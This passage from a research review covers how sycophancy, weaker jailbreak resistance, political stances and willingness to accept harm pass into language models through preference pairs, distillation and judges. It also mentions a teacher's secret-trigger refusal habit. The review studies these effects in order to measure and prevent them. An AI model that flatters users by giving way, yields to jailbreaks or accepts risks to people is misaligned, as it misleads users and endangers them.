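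That theorem does not apply to the sycophancy result, because the Qwen writers and the Olmo student do not share starting weights. Transfer between unrelated models failed in most of Cloud and colleagues' tests. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures, so a shared origin helps but is not necessary. The sycophancy experiment also differed in that the Qwen models were ordinary public releases and the student learned from the contrast between them, whereas Cloud and colleagues planted the trait and trained the student to imitate.

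### Refusals, opinions and variety

Sycophancy is the best-studied trait to pass through preference pairs, but there is evidence for others, including refusal habits. Geng and colleagues saw the trained model lose jailbreak resistance when the model that wrote the chosen completions was less resistant than the one that wrote the rejected completions, as one would expect from the log-ratio argument.

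Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tuned six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 10,000 safety prompts and measured how often jailbreak prompts then succeeded. Jailbreaks succeeded least often against models trained only on their own completions, ranked by a reward model. They succeeded more often against models trained on judged completions from a pool of 6 or 11 models, and most often against models trained to prefer other completions to their own, whether these came from GPT-4o, another stronger model or the human-preferred responses in the original dataset.

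GPT-4o writes carefully, so these students did not inherit carelessness from it, but they apparently learned to recognise its style instead of its caution. The training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could easily separate the chosen completions from the rejected ones.

How much DPO shifts a model's political stance seems to depend on whether the chosen and rejected completions take different stances. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, asked models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and had GPT-4o classify each reply as supporting, neutral or opposed. On three topics, DPO on UltraFeedback, where the chosen and rejected completions mostly take similar stances, changed the share of replies taking any one stance by at most 13 percentage points. The team then built pairs in which one completion argued for a position and the other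 against it. DPO on those pairs raised the share of replies supporting immigration by 53 percentage points in one model that already leaned that way.

A student model can also pick up its teacher's opinions from text that expresses none, at least in supervised training. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained teachers to side with one political, religious or educational group, then had them answer questions from tests such as GSM8K. Students from three model families trained on these answers shifted towards their teacher's group in every combination. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, found the same with attitudes to harm. They trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept risks to people in pursuit of a goal and another to avoid them, then trained students only on correct answers to science and maths questions. A Qwen2.5-7B student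 avoided the harmful option in 59 per cent of test scenarios after learning from the cautious teacher and in 31 per cent after learning from the other.

Asking another model to rewrite the answers did not remove that difference. Ignoring the roughly 2 per cent of tokens where the two teachers would have written different words narrowed it from 28 to 20 points for one student and from 23 to 10 for another. Nobody has yet shown that ignoring such tokens works for preference pairs.

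Some traits transfer poorly. Tang and Yen saw no consistent change in how often student models refused harmful requests. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that a teacher model's habit of refusing only when a secret trigger appears mostly fails to transfer to students trained on its text.

Loss of variety is harder to attribute to the models that wrote the data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, had each stage of Olmo 3 answer the same prompts 16 times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The chat model lost 38 per cent of the base model's variety during supervised fine-tuning and a further 23 per cent of it during DPO. The reasoning model lost 62 per cent during supervised fine-tuning, where its data came from only two teachers, and 4 per cent during DPO. The small number of teachers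 may explain the larger loss in fine-tuning, but the two models' data also differed in other ways, and part of the loss is due to wrong answers disappearing.

The trained model can also take on traits from the judge. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a judge instructed to love cats chose between number lists that a neutral copy of the same model had written, and DPO on its choices made the student favour cats. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar but small effect for harshness, through a judge's scores.

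### What to measure before generating the data

A dataset maker can test the candidate writers before generating any data. The two-turn test takes 11,000 short conversations per model, which is very little work compared with generating a full dataset. It makes sense to compare the likely writers of chosen completions with the likely writers of rejected ones in the same way on any behaviour that matters in the finished model, such as resistance to jailbreaks, political stance or willingness to accept harm. A rare trait needs a large sample, because a small denominator makes the ratio unstable. At Qwen3-0.6B's rate, 1,000 conversations would yield about six cases of giving way, and a few more or fewer would change the ratio considerably.

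For a judged pool, Blank and colleagues average the writers' rates, weighting each writer by the number of chosen or rejected completions it supplied. The judged half of the Olmo 3 data fits the same line as the fixed pairs. They could not do this for the original Tülu 3 data because it does not record which model wrote each completion, though that information is easy to keep.

Using a pool of models to write completions dilutes the quirks of any one model, but not a trait that is more common in the stronger models. If the stronger models are also more sycophantic, even a fair judge will choose their completions more often, and sycophancy will appear mostly in the chosen completions. This probably explains why the judged half of Olmo 3's data still raised the rate from 12.5 to 21.1 per cent. The Tülu 3 pool lowered it, so the outcome depends on which models are in the pool, not just on how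 varied they are.

Ordinary benchmarks can miss these traits. DPO on the fixed-pair data tripled Olmo 3's sycophancy while raising its MMLU accuracy from 56.3 to 57.7 per cent. MMLU did not detect the sycophancy because it presents each question once and never challenges the model's answer. In *More is Less*, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.63 on five general benchmarks with each of seven ways of making the data, but the same methods differed sharply in safety when the team applied them to safety prompts. An average can only reflect a trait that at least one of its tests provokes, so the tuned model needs the same behavioural tests as the models that wrote its data.
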